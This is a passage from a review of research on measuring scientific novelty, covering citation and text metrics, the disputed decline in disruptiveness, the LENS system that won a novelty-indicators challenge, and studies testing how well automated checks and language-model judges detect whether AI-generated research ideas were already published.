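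Even the rare-pair score may partly measure something other than novelty. Fontana and colleagues (2020) tested both journal metrics and, according to Zhao and Zhang's summary, found that Uzzi's overlapped with interdisciplinarity and that Wang, Veugelers and Stephan's captured only structural features of citation networks.

The overlap arises because the expected number of joint citations takes no account of fields, so a study can score well just by citing across them, even if it has no new idea. This may also explain why Bornmann and colleagues found their largest effect for drug targets, since that work often combines genetics, chemistry and clinical medicine. They controlled only for publication year. A harder test would be to compare papers that cross fields to the same degree and see whether experts find the higher-scoring ones more novel.

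A paper's reference list may not show where its idea came from. Bornmann and Tahamtan had earlier interviewed researchers who had written landmark papers in bibliometrics. The interviewees mostly traced their ideas to practical problems and conversations with colleagues, and used the literature to put the ideas in context. Zhao and Zhang caution that the interviews were too few to generalise from.

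### Text metrics and authors' ratings

Text-based metrics don't use the reference list, but much of their validation relies on weak tests. In *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators*, Shibayama, Wu and colleagues (2026) list two common ones, comparing Nobel papers with other papers and comparing review articles with original research. They instead asked researchers whether a recent paper of their own had created, discovered or explained something that nobody had previously reported, or had only improved on earlier work. They received 2,226 replies, a response rate of 9.3%, and compared the answers with seven metrics.

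Among the text metrics, Yin and colleagues' measure of a paper's distance from earlier papers best matched authors' own judgments of novelty. The odds that an author called their paper novel were 1.33 times as high for each standard deviation the paper scored above others in its field. The odds ratio was 1.13 for new phrases and for new pairs of phrases, compared with 1.17 for the rare-pair score.

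Small choices in the calculation mattered as much as the choice of metric. Arts and colleagues' version of text distance had an odds ratio of only 1.07, and Uzzi's original z-score had one of 1.06. Neither was clearly different from no effect, though a revised version of the z-score passed. Counting new words instead of new phrases gave an odds ratio of 0.99. Embeddings that account for a word's context also did better than embeddings that give each word one fixed meaning. A successful validation therefore applies only to the formula and implementation tested, and a variant built into an AI scientist needs its own validation.

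Shibayama and colleagues also tested the metrics on 684 Nobel papers, each matched with another paper from the same journal and year, and the metrics ranked differently. Text distance, which had been the best text metric on authors' ratings, came last of all seven, with an odds ratio of 1.36. The odds ratio was 5.60 for new pairs of phrases and 6.72 for the disruption index. Nobel papers are famous for how people later used them, and the disruption index also draws on later use. On authors' ratings, the metrics that need later papers had no clear advantage over those that can be computed at publication.

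The survey also asked whether the paper had gone against the mainstream view when it appeared, and the metrics were poor at identifying papers that had. This fits the F1000Prime results, in which papers tagged "controversial" (for challenging established dogma) scored lower on rare journal pairs. A paper that disputes the accepted explanation of an effect will probably cite the same journals and use the same words as the papers it disputes.

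Metrics also differ in the kinds of novelty they detect. According to Zhao and Zhang, an earlier survey by Shibayama, Yin and Matsumoto found that the distance between a paper's references was related to authors' claims of new theories, phenomena and materials, but new methods are missing from that list. In the newer survey, some metrics worked across many disciplines and others in only a few. Some graded papers as unoriginal, improved or novel, while others detected novelty without measuring its degree.

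### Has science become less disruptive?

The best-known claim made with any of these metrics is that the average disruption index of papers and patents fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010, ending close to zero in various disciplines (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023, in *Nature*). *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) notes that the Trump administration cited the finding in a policy paper on restructuring American research funding.

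Vincent Holst and colleagues argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that the decline comes largely from faults in the data. They mainly criticize the treatment of papers and patents that have no references in the database. *Nature* published their critique in August 2026.

If the pump study's references are missing from the database, no later paper can count as citing its sources, so n_j and n_k are both zero. The index then becomes n_i / n_i, so the study gets the highest possible score, 1, as soon as one paper cites it.

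Suppose, hypothetically, that every paper with complete records has an index of 0.02, whatever its year, and every paper without references in the database has an index of 1. If 30% of papers from 1950 lack references, the average for that year is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 0.31. If only 1% of papers from 2010 lack them, the average is about 0.03. The average has fallen by about 90% although no paper became less disruptive. Researchers dispute how many papers actually lack references in the database and how much of the decline remains when those papers are excluded.

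Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Nature* with criticisms of Holst and colleagues' own data and methods, and Holst and colleagues answered again online. Curry and Waltman describe the exchange as technical and rather fractious, and decline to say who is right. The two sides use different data. The original study drew partly on the Web of Science, which Park, Leahey and Funk were not allowed to share, so Holst and colleagues used SciSciNet instead. In October, *Meta Morsels 3* (Curry, 2026) reported signs of a possible compromise but no full resolution.

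People still draw policy conclusions from the disruption index. A 2026 article in *Science* by Cui and colleagues argued that scientists' work becomes less disruptive as they age, and linked this to the absence of mandatory retirement. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the premise in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. Even if Park, Leahey and Funk are right about the trend, it would be a trend in how people cite, and concluding that there is a shortage of new ideas would take a further argument.

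### The Novelty Indicators Challenge

The largest attempt to check novelty metrics against experts, the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, finished in June 2026. Each of the thirty teams that entered had to score a long list of papers for novelty, and the £300,000 prize was for the scores that best matched those of human experts. The University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit ran the competition with the UKRI Metascience Unit, a British government team that studies how research works, and partners including RAND Europe and Challenge Works. The organisers thought existing metrics had not caught on because nobody had validated them at scale and across fields.

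The organisers drew a random sample of recent papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Experts in the relevant field received the full text of each paper and rated its novelty (Demes, 2026, *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?*). The teams never saw the ratings, and the judges didn't know which team had submitted which scores. The project involved over 41,000 experts and 37,480 papers (Anajama, 2026, *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project explores how AI can spot*). The organisers gave no fixed definition of novelty, so a paper could earn a high rating for a theory, a method, a dataset, a discovery or a combination of old ideas.

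The winner was LENS (LLM-Evaluated Novelty and Significance), from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany. It uses a language model to read a paper and some of the works it cites, and to reconstruct from them what was known in the field and which questions were open. The model then assesses what the paper added, collects arguments for and against its novelty, and gives a score from 0 to 100 with a confidence interval and a written justification.

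It is hard to say how closely LENS matched the experts, because the announcements from Sussex and Jülich, and Demes's account, give its rank but no correlation or error rate. LENS won on every criterion according to Jülich's press release, *AI identifies scientific novelty* (2026), but on most according to Demes. Ben Steyn, co-head of the Metascience Unit, said that a computer can detect the experts' consensus more reliably than any given human can. That may not be hard to do, because the experts often disagreed. There was also only about one expert per paper, so unless many of them rated several papers each, a typical paper's benchmark score is one person's opinion, which even a perfect measure of the field's consensus would often fail to match.

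Agreement with experts also doesn't show what the experts were rating. Samuel Kieling of the Jülich team says that, for them, novelty means more than being dissimilar from earlier work, and that what matters is the contribution to scientific progress. That is reasonable to measure, but it mixes novelty with importance. If experts mix them too, LENS would agree with them more closely by doing the same. Testing whether LENS scores reflect novelty separately from quality (discriminant validity) would require expert ratings of quality for the same papers.

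LENS would also have trouble with the pump study. It takes its information about the field from the works that a paper cites, and the pump study doesn't cite the railway-bearing experiment. Unless the language model happens to recall that experiment from its training data, LENS could give the study a high score and justify the score persuasively.

A system that reads text may respond to the way authors describe their work. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) searched the abstracts of 99,245 articles submitted to Britain's national research assessment for 282 three-word phrases that claim novelty. Abstracts with such a phrase had higher average ChatGPT scores in all four broad research areas. In 30 of 34 narrower fields, the gap was wider for originality than for significance or rigour. This doesn't prove that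 the phrases raised the scores, because, as Kousha and Thelwall say, the articles that claim novelty may be more novel. But it is a reason to test LENS by adding and removing such claims without changing the research.

OpenAlex is considering whether to publish LENS scores for works in its catalogue. Demes notes that the validation so far covers only journal articles, that publishing the method would make it easier to write papers that score well, and that people could misuse the scores to judge individual researchers. In Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026), Steyn describes the work as exploratory, with no commitment to deploy such indicators. He argues that a set of validated indicators would be better than having off-the-shelf AI tools review papers.

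### One paper or a thousand

Suppose authors in some field call half of their average-scoring papers novel. With the odds ratio of 1.33 for text distance, they would say the same of about 57% of papers that score one standard deviation higher. That difference is too small to be much use in judging a single paper. Among a thousand such papers, though, authors would call about 570 novel instead of 500, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Shibayama and colleagues therefore advise using several metrics, and using them in aggregate.

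A high score for a single paper therefore shows only that the paper cites journals that people rarely cite together, or uses a phrase that doesn't appear in earlier abstracts. That can be a good reason to read it, and a reader can then judge whether the pair or phrase reflects a new idea.

Averaging over many papers removes errors that differ from paper to paper, but not errors that a whole group shares. If the critics of the disruption study are right, its average over millions of papers was very precise but mostly reflected missing references. Comparing two groups is safer when they match in field, year, document type and reference list length, and when the databases cover both equally well.

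All of these studies validated the metrics on papers by human researchers. AI scientists may choose references differently, pad their abstracts with unusual phrases, or claim novelty more often, and any of these habits could raise or lower their papers' average score. Experts would have to rate samples of AI and human papers without knowing which is which, and the same score would have to correspond to the same rating in both groups, before a gap in scores could be treated as a gap in novelty.

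## Can automated checks tell a new idea from one already published?

An AI scientist must choose an idea before anyone can cite or rate the result, and many systems use an automated search for earlier work to make that choice. Two studies from early 2025 found that these searches failed to catch some ideas that had already been published.

### Old ideas that passed

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts in language processing to assume that AI-generated research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. Of the 50 documents, 36 were proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for the study with an idea generator released by Chenglei Si and colleagues. The other 14 were examples that developers had published to showcase their systems, four from Si's team and ten from The AI Scientist.

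The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every part of the method matches a part of one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method was a mix of two or three earlier works. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score based on their replies. After this step, 12 documents (24%) still scored 4 or 5. The figure was 36% if cases where they couldn't reach the source's authors were included. Five of the 12 were among the 14 showcased examples.

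One showcased proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", follows step by step the method of a 2023 paper on measuring a language model's confidence, but uses new names, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". Experts in Si's own study had missed the match, probably because they were rating novelty and not looking for a source.

People told to find plagiarism may find too much of it, and in four cases the source's authors lowered the score by two points or more. The experts also examined no human-written proposals, so the study can't show that AI systems copy more than people do. But the novelty checks did miss clear cases. Si's generator searches the academic database Semantic Scholar for up to ten rounds, selects the ten most relevant papers, and has a model compare the proposal with each. This check removes only about 1% of proposals.

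Gupta and Pruthi tested which step of automated checking is weakest by having GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as disguised proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognised 89% of the copies when given both the proposal and its source. When the models had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, Claude caught 51% and GPT-4o 69%. Finding the source was therefore a bigger problem than comparing it with the proposal. Two other tools, the plagiarism service Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar, caught none of the 36 copies they received. But every proposal in this test was a copy, so a check that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

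In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the first version of The AI Scientist on a single topic, reducing the energy that recommender systems use. They supplied two ideas and the system generated ten more. Its novelty check, which had occasionally rejected ideas in earlier trials, labelled all twelve as novel, although at least four were already known. One was micro-batching, a familiar way of training a model on very small groups of examples. Another was e-fold cross-validation, which a Semantic Scholar search for that name would have found. Beel and colleagues blame the check's reliance on keyword matching.

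### Tests that need no novelty labels

Both studies depended on people who knew the literature. Liu and Zhai avoid this by changing a paper's reference pool and checking whether its novelty score moves in the right direction. They define the right direction with three axioms about how a score should respond to the pool's coverage, relevance and date.

The tests used 100 papers in each of ten areas of AI research, with about 1,200 to 1,900 papers available per area. Eight systems took all the tests, and two more took only the redundancy tests. The table shows how often the eight systems' scores moved in the right direction. A score that doesn't move counts as a failure, and random scores would pass at most half the time.

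| System | What it uses | Exact copy added | Reworded copy added | Quarter of claims added | Pool from a distant field | Later papers instead of the newest earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues' metric | Distance to the nearest paper | 100% | 99% | 66% | 100% | 42% |
| Relative neighbour density | Isolation compared with neighbours | 99% | 97% | 53% | 99% | 36% |
| SemNovel | Distances on a two-dimensional map | 43% | 40% | 51% | 5% | 54% |
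| FastTextLOF | Isolation of the paper's title | 52% | 50% | – | 65% | 50% |
| NovaScore | Claim-by-claim comparison | 73% | 49% | 43% | 46% | 31% |
| AI Scientist check (three areas) | Search and a language-model judge | 70% | 73% | 50% | 89% | 40% |
| RAG-Novelty | Language-model rating with retrieved context | 28% | 26% | 24% | 29% | 17% |
| AutoResearchClaw's filter | Shared keywords and similar titles | 100% | 60% | 2% | 3% | 2% |

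The two best embedding metrics catch nearly every copy, even a reworded one, and cost little to run. SemNovel's 5% pass rate is misleading because SemNovel redraws its map for every pool. With a fixed map, it passed the same test at least 99% of the time.

Claims scattered over several papers are much harder to detect. For the "quarter of claims" test, Liu and Zhai took some of the claims in a paper's abstract, reworded them and added each to a different earlier paper, so that no single earlier paper looked much like the one under test. Even when they planted all of the paper's claims this way, its average distance to the nearest paper fell only from 0.230 to 0.206. A large fall might be wrong, because joining known claims into a coherent whole can be a contribution in itself, but the test only requires the score to fall by any amount.

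The same weakness showed up in real disputes over novelty. In ICLR reviews, Liu and Zhai found 197 cases where a reviewer cited an earlier paper as a reason to doubt a submission's novelty. Adding the cited paper to the pool lowered the nearest-paper score in only 25% of cases and left it unchanged in the rest, because the score depends only on the closest paper and the cited one typically ranked about eighth in closeness. NovaScore, which compares claims, moved in the right direction 47 times and the wrong direction 47 times.

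No system reliably detected when later work had absorbed an idea, even for papers whose later pool included work that cited them. Liu and Zhai suggest that the scores partly reflect when the pool's papers were written, since language becomes less like a paper's own the further the pool is from it in time, whether earlier or later. If another team publishes the pump study's idea while the agent is still running experiments, repeating the check with an updated pool might not lower the score.

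### Agreement with reviewers can mislead

The axioms are also meant to avoid a problem with human ratings, which mix novelty with quality. Liu and Zhai compared the eight systems' scores with ICLR reviewers' novelty scores on the papers that reviewers agreed were most and least novel. For technical novelty, seven systems had correlations between −0.12 and 0.18. RAG-Novelty had a correlation of 0.69, which would count as a success in most validation studies.

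That correlation vanished among the accepted papers alone. This is weaker evidence than it seems that RAG-Novelty had been measuring quality instead of novelty, because 88 of the 89 accepted papers came from the high-novelty group, leaving hardly any difference in novelty for a system to detect.

Two other results are more convincing. They show that RAG-Novelty's rating hardly depends on earlier work, so it isn't measuring novelty, however well it agrees with reviewers. The model reads a paper's title and abstract along with summary statistics about similar papers. When Liu and Zhai replaced those statistics with a random other paper's, the correlation barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68. As the table shows, putting an exact copy in the pool lowered the score only 28% of the time.

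### Breaking an idea into claims

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, propose a check called ClaimNov, which is built on claim-level assessment. It judges the novelty of each contribution separately before deciding on the whole idea, in five steps:

1. **Extraction.** A small language model lists the idea's contributions, usually two or three, and labels each as a problem, a method, a resource or a result. It does the same for the abstract of every paper in the reference pool.
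2. **Retrieval.** For each claim, the program uses embeddings to find the most similar claims with the same label, taking at most one from each paper. It retrieves ten in a small pool and up to forty in a large one.
3. **Entailment rating.** The small model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully covered). The program converts a rating ℓ to (ℓ − 1)/4, so the values run from 0 to 1.
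4. **Aggregation.** The program combines the ratings into a coverage score for each claim and a novelty score for the whole idea.
5. **Verdict.** A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the claims with their closest matches and decides whether any one paper already tackles the same core problem with the same core approach. If so, it rejects the idea and names the paper.

To calculate coverage, the program sorts a claim's matches from strongest to weakest, e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, and gives each match half the weight of the one before:

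coverage = (e₁ + αe₂ + α²e₃ + …) / (1 + α + α² + …), with α = 0.5

Suppose the pump study claims the method of running vibrations through a heartbeat program, and the search returns three earlier claims rated 4, 3 and 2. These ratings correspond to values of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Coverage is (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.0625) / 1.75 = 0.61, so the claim's novelty is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39.

The idea's overall coverage is a weighted average, with weights of 0.4 for problems, 0.3 for results, 0.2 for methods and 0.1 for resources. If the study claims a new problem with a coverage of 0.2 as well as the method with a coverage of 0.61, its overall coverage is (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.61) / 0.6 = 0.34 and its novelty is 1 − 0.34 = 0.66. The weights reflect a view of what matters in AI research, and Liu and colleagues expect other fields to need different ones.

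Under this formula, a claim with an exact precedent can still look half new. If one of ten retrieved claims covers it completely and the other nine are unrelated, coverage is only about 0.5. The ratings also did little better than chance when Liu and colleagues used them to separate claims that reviewers had called new from those they had called established, scoring 0.546 where chance is 0.5. Liu and colleagues found no good cutoff for the score alone, so the last step gives the evidence to a stronger model.

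### What the older checks reject

Liu and colleagues tested ClaimNov and seven existing checks on 1,060 proposals in four datasets:

- **Disguised papers (400).** Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote 100 recent machine-learning papers as new proposals, at four levels of disguise. A check should reject the proposal when the original is in the pool and keep it when the original is missing. The main results use 380 of them.
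- **Later-realised ideas (400).** The same model generated ideas from papers published in 2025. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, selected ideas with at least one contribution that appeared in papers published after March 2026 and none that appeared in the earlier pool. A check should keep these.
- **Disputed papers (160).** These are ICLR submissions in which a reviewer said that an earlier paper had already made one of the contributions. A check should find that paper, but one old contribution isn't enough to reject the whole proposal.
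- **Hybrids (100).** Each is a later-realised idea with one earlier paper's contribution added. A check should keep the idea and name the paper.

The table gives the rates for each check. Sonnet 4.6 is the judge in every check that uses a language model. The eighth row is for a simplified version of OpenNovelty, another claim-level system.

| Check | Copies caught | Same proposals rejected with the source removed | Later-realised ideas rejected | Hybrids kept |
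|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 100% | 24% | 51.8% | 18% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 95% | 31% | 39.2% | 29% |
| Si and colleagues' filter | 100% | 94% | 96.0% | 0% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 98.5% | 2% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 3.8% | 76% |
| AutoResearchClaw's filter | 22% | 0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| OpenNovelty-style check | 99.7% | 10% | 11.5% | 83% |
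| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% | 91% |

Most of the older checks that catch copies also reject many new ideas. Si and colleagues' filter caught all 380 copies, but it also rejected 359 of the same proposals once the source paper was removed, so a rejection is almost no evidence that the idea is old. AutoResearchClaw's filter and ScholarEval raised no false alarms because they rejected so few proposals. ScholarEval has no pass mark of its own. With the most favourable pass mark, it would catch 94% of copies with 29.5% false alarms.

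The exception is CoI-Agent, which searches for similar papers and rejects an idea only if one is nearly identical. It caught one more copy than ClaimNov and had a false-alarm rate of 3.8%. Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two on whole proposals after accounting for many proposals sharing a source. ClaimNov's final verdict costs about a quarter as much as CoI-Agent's check, but its earlier steps raise the total cost. In a small trial with about 180 papers in each pool, ClaimNov cost $0.087 for each idea the system settled on, compared with $0.047 for CoI-Agent.

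The AI Scientist's check approved all twelve ideas in Beel and colleagues' trial, but in this one it rejected every copy and about half of the later-realised ideas. The procedure was much the same, but this trial used a newer model to judge the ideas and searched a short list of closely related papers instead of Semantic Scholar. An error rate measured for one combination of procedure, model and database may therefore not hold when a developer changes any of them.

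### Claims or whole proposals?

Breaking an idea into claims helps mainly with ideas that are partly new. ClaimNov kept 91 of the 100 hybrids, while CoI-Agent kept 76. It also rejected 3% of the disputed papers that ICLR had accepted, compared with 10% for CoI-Agent. These disputes are imperfect evidence, since human annotators judged only 59 of a sample of 100 genuine.

Liu and colleagues also removed the claims from ClaimNov and gave the same judge the eight most similar abstracts. The judge caught slightly more copies, but false alarms rose from 1.5% to 11.8%. Another variant, which rejected an idea if any single paper had already established its central claim, caught every copy but also rejected 56.8% of later-realised ideas. Comparing claims separately and then judging the idea as a whole worked best.

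ClaimNov is worse at identifying which part of an idea is old. It almost always identified the source of disguised copies, but it ranked the paper behind the added contribution first in only 25 of the 100 hybrids. A standard keyword search over the whole proposal did so in 74. When Liu and colleagues combined that search with ClaimNov's verdict, 67 hybrids both passed and were matched to the right paper.

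*OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to produce this kind of evidence for peer reviewers. It extracts up to three contributions from a paper, searches for each using several wordings, and compares the full text with up to ten candidates per contribution. If it concludes that an earlier paper undermines a claim, it must quote a passage from both papers. A program then looks for those passages in the originals. If the program can't find them, the system withdraws the objection, so it will miss some earlier work to avoid accusing authors falsely.

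Liu and Zhai tested OpenNovelty by planting earlier work for it to find. It named the planted paper for every exact copy and for 96% to 100% of reworded copies. When claims were scattered over several papers, it named planted work in 76% to 78% of cases, the best result for such claims in their study. It raised no objection based on planted work for the 99 papers where they had planted nothing. The test covered only 100 papers in two areas, and each assessment used about half a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Zhang and colleagues had run OpenNovelty on more than 500 ICLR submissions but had not yet compared its results with expert judgements.

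### Disguised copies and accidental repeats

ClaimNov's 97% catch rate applies to copies that a model made on purpose. Each copy takes its problem, method and findings from one paper, so nearly all its claims trace back to that paper. When an AI scientist repeats old work by accident, its paper may match the earlier one less closely, as with the pump study and the railway-bearing experiment.

Liu and colleagues also looked at such cases. Of the 3,000 ideas that Sonnet 4.6 had generated, Opus 4.6 flagged 837 as already done by a paper in the pool. The team ran ClaimNov on 407 of these, and it rejected only 18%. The version without claims, where the judge read similar abstracts, rejected 55%.

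Opus 4.6 may have been wrong about many of these, and the comparison favours the second judge because it read the same abstracts as Opus 4.6. But human annotators checked 15 of the ideas and agreed that nine were old. A version of ClaimNov that always retrieves ten claims rejected one of the nine. The second judge rejected seven, but it also rejected three of the six ideas that the annotators considered new. The sample is small, but it suggests that ClaimNov's low false-alarm rate comes partly from rejecting few ideas other than close copies.

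The later-realised ideas, which the dataset labels as new, have a similar problem. Annotators examined 45 of them and judged that papers in the pool had already done 17. After weighting the sample to represent all 400 ideas, Liu and colleagues estimate that only about 60% were new. ClaimNov rejected two of the 28 ideas that the annotators confirmed as new. It kept all 17 that they judged old, which the dataset's labels counted as a success.

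The team also designed both ClaimNov and the test, and Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and judged the proposals. With every item used to develop the method left out, ClaimNov had a 96.5% catch rate and 0.7% false alarms, so tuning on the test doesn't seem to explain the result. Changing the judge had a larger effect. With the open model gpt-oss-120b as the judge, ClaimNov caught 83% of a subset of 347 copies and raised one false alarm in 400. With Llama 4 Maverick, it caught 88% and raised 26 false alarms. Changing the prompt given to a language-model judge is another source of error.

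### From twenty papers to the literature

The pools for the disguised papers held at most 20 papers each, while a real search covers millions, so ClaimNov hardly had to search. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the pools to about 200 papers for 40 of the source papers, ClaimNov still caught all 40 of the most lightly disguised copies, but it caught 28 of the most heavily disguised ones, down from 35.

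*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested search on a larger scale. Language models created each test paper by merging two to four scientific articles, and teams had to find the sources among 100,000 articles. About two thirds of the 200 merged papers in the main test were in physics, so the result isn't limited to AI research. The best system found 85% of the sources in its top ten results and 96% in its top hundred. It searched for each sentence separately, which worked better than searching for longer passages or the whole document.

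This suggests that search can find most of the sources behind a complete machine-written paper, at least when traces of them survive. Greiner-Petter and colleagues had selected papers whose traces were recoverable but not obvious. A novelty check usually starts from only a paragraph, so it has far fewer sentences to search for. The competition also didn't test for false alarms, because every paper had sources to find. An AI scientist would still have to decide which of the hundred results, if any, already reported the same work.

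Even a good search covers only what its database contains. OpenNovelty's mildest verdict on a claim is "cannot refute", and Zhang and colleagues stress that this applies only to the papers it retrieved, so a paper that refutes the claim may still exist. Their database can miss very recent preprints, papers in other languages and specialist collections. The system also can't reliably compare formulas, and it ignores figures and tables, so it may overlook a precedent reported in a paper's results. Authors could make earlier work even harder to find by using vague terms or leaving out connections to it.

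Finding the right earlier paper doesn't settle whether an idea is new either. Du and colleagues had annotators judge 175 proposals for which the decisive earlier paper was in the input. Of these, 71 named something else as the new part, and in 37 of those 71, the same paper had already established that too. If the pump agent found the railway-bearing study and claimed instead that its way of filtering the vibrations was new, somebody would have to check whether the railway engineer had also done that.

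Du and colleagues built a method, RINI, to make this second check. It links each claim to a passage in the earlier paper, tests whatever the proposal says is still new against the same paper, and then edits only the sentences that claim too much. On 240 proposals that needed correcting, human annotators judged 72.2% of RINI's revisions successful, compared with 39.1% for a model that revised the text directly with the same evidence and 11.7% for a model that revised without the earlier paper. However, RINI is given the decisive paper, which an AI scientist would first have to find.

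## Can a language model judge how new an idea is?

Even when a search returns the right earlier papers, a novelty check must still determine whether the idea differs from them enough to count as new. Most checks use a language model for this.

### Rating one idea or choosing between two

A language model can rate a single idea or choose the more novel of two. In the pump study, researchers could ask it whether running vibrations through a heartbeat program is novel enough for a leading conference. They could also ask it whether that idea is more novel than the proposal that pumps in a network fail together, like people catching an infection. Comparing two ideas avoids the need for a pass mark, but the model can still pick a winner when both ideas are old.

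Systems that generate ideas use both formats to filter them. With ratings, a system can drop every idea that scores below a pass mark. With choices, it can run a tournament in which each idea is compared with several others and those with the most wins advance. Builders also use judges to report how well their system performs, by having a judge compare its ideas with a rival's and counting the wins. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, note that each new system typically comes with its own judge, and that its builders rarely test how the judge's design affects the results. If the same judge both selects and grades a system's ideas, the ideas it overrates also raise the reported score.

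### The same ideas under different prompts

Sternlicht and colleagues tested judges by changing one design choice at a time. To get ideas of known novelty, they had Claude Opus 4.6 search the reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 for passages that affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. A PhD student checked 50 of the passages and agreed with the model's reading of 47. The test has three groups of ideas:

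- **Novel papers (154).** The conference accepted them, their ratings were in the top tenth of their research area, and most reviewers praised their originality while none disputed it.
- **Less novel papers (145).** The conference rejected them, their ratings were in the bottom tenth, and most reviewers disputed their originality while none praised it.
- **Generated ideas (154).** Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each one in a single pass, knowing only the research area and with no access to the literature. The study assumes that all of them are less novel than the novel papers.

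The judges were six models whose training data ended before the submission deadline. They read only abstracts, with experimental results removed. For a single idea, each judge answered three times and the majority decided. For a pair, it answered three times in each order, and an even split counted as a tie.

The standard prompt defines novelty and warns against crediting haphazard combinations of known methods. With this prompt, the judges chose the more novel paper in 74% to 84% of pairs. That accuracy is modest for papers from opposite ends of the ratings. It may also overstate how well the judges detect novelty, because the two groups differ in quality too.

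The judges varied much more when a generated idea replaced the less novel paper. The table shows how often each judge chose the human paper under four prompts, counting ties as failures.

| Judge | Standard prompt | "Which did reviewers judge novel?" | "Which is novel?" | "Which did reviewers judge more novel?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 60% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 92% | 58% | 60% |
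| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86% | 100% | 73% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63% | 79% | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 82% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 94% | 41% | 60% |

When Sternlicht and colleagues told GPT-5.4 that reviewers at a top AI conference had judged one idea in each pair novel and the other not, it picked the novel idea in 94% of pairs. Without that statement, its accuracy fell to 41%, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Under the shorter prompt, it rated the two ideas as tied in about a tenth of pairs, so it was close to guessing and not consistently wrong.

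The statement about reviewers isn't true of these pairs, because nobody had reviewed the generated ideas. It may help by turning the task into predicting which abstract did well at a conference, which a model could do by recognising a real paper. To test whether writing style explained the gap between GPT-5.4's results under the two prompts, Sternlicht and colleagues converted every idea into the same format, a purpose followed by a mechanism. The gap grew to 68 points, so style alone doesn't explain it.

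They argue that the instability doesn't depend on their labels, since two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. This argument is slightly too strong, because the prompts contain different questions, and reviewers may fail to recognise the more novel of two ideas. But a builder could reasonably use any of these prompts to measure novelty, and wouldn't expect the choice to change half the verdicts.

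The prompt's wording can also change which of two systems appears more original. Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas generated by Opus 4.5 with ideas generated by Sonnet 4.5. The largest change came with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, which preferred Opus's ideas in 38% of pairs under the standard prompt and 67% under the prompt about what reviewers judged novel. For the three GPT judges, the stronger system's share of wins moved by at most about 7 points, although individual verdicts still changed.

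### Are the generated ideas less novel?

The accuracy figures for generated ideas assume that each one is less novel than the human paper it is compared with. This is plausible for a single attempt by an older model that was given no literature. But in earlier work by Si and colleagues, experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than ideas written by other experts. The human ideas in the new test are much harder to beat, since they come from top-rated papers that reviewers had praised for originality.

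To check the assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were human. The sample was deliberately difficult, with 25 pairs that Opus 4.6, the most accurate judge, had got wrong and five that it had got right. Four of the 25 used ideas from GPT-5.4. If the judge's apparent errors were actually cases where the generated idea was good, this sample should have contained some.

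The professor chose the human idea all 30 times and considered none of the generated ideas novel. One generated idea was to track how events in sound, vision and language influence each other over time. The professor called it a "generic shallow combination" and cited a paper from 2019.

This makes widespread mislabelling unlikely, but it is one person's opinion across many areas of AI. The professor also followed the standard prompt, including its warning about combinations, so a reader who gave more credit to recombination might have chosen differently. Removing that warning and two others lowered all six judges' accuracy on these pairs, which fits the professor's view that the generated ideas relied heavily on familiar parts. The assumption is less safe for newer generators, especially those that search the literature.

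### More searching and more reasoning

Giving judges five abstracts of related work helped some by up to 16 points and made little difference to others. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which GPT-5.4 was right without the abstracts and wrong with them. In some of these, the model matched each part of an idea to a different paper and dismissed the combination, which reviewers had called new.

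In other cases, the abstracts made an old idea look new. One generated idea combined data on taste and smell with images, language and sound. GPT-5.4 called it a broad composition of known components when judging it without the abstracts, but called it novel with them because none of the five papers covered the whole idea. The prompt may have encouraged this by defining novelty in relation to the papers provided.

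A stronger search didn't solve the problem. When rating single ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited web searches, scored 78 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure out of 100 that gives every category equal weight. Opus 4.6, with the usual five abstracts, scored 11 points higher at about a tenth of the cost. Because the judges use different models, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

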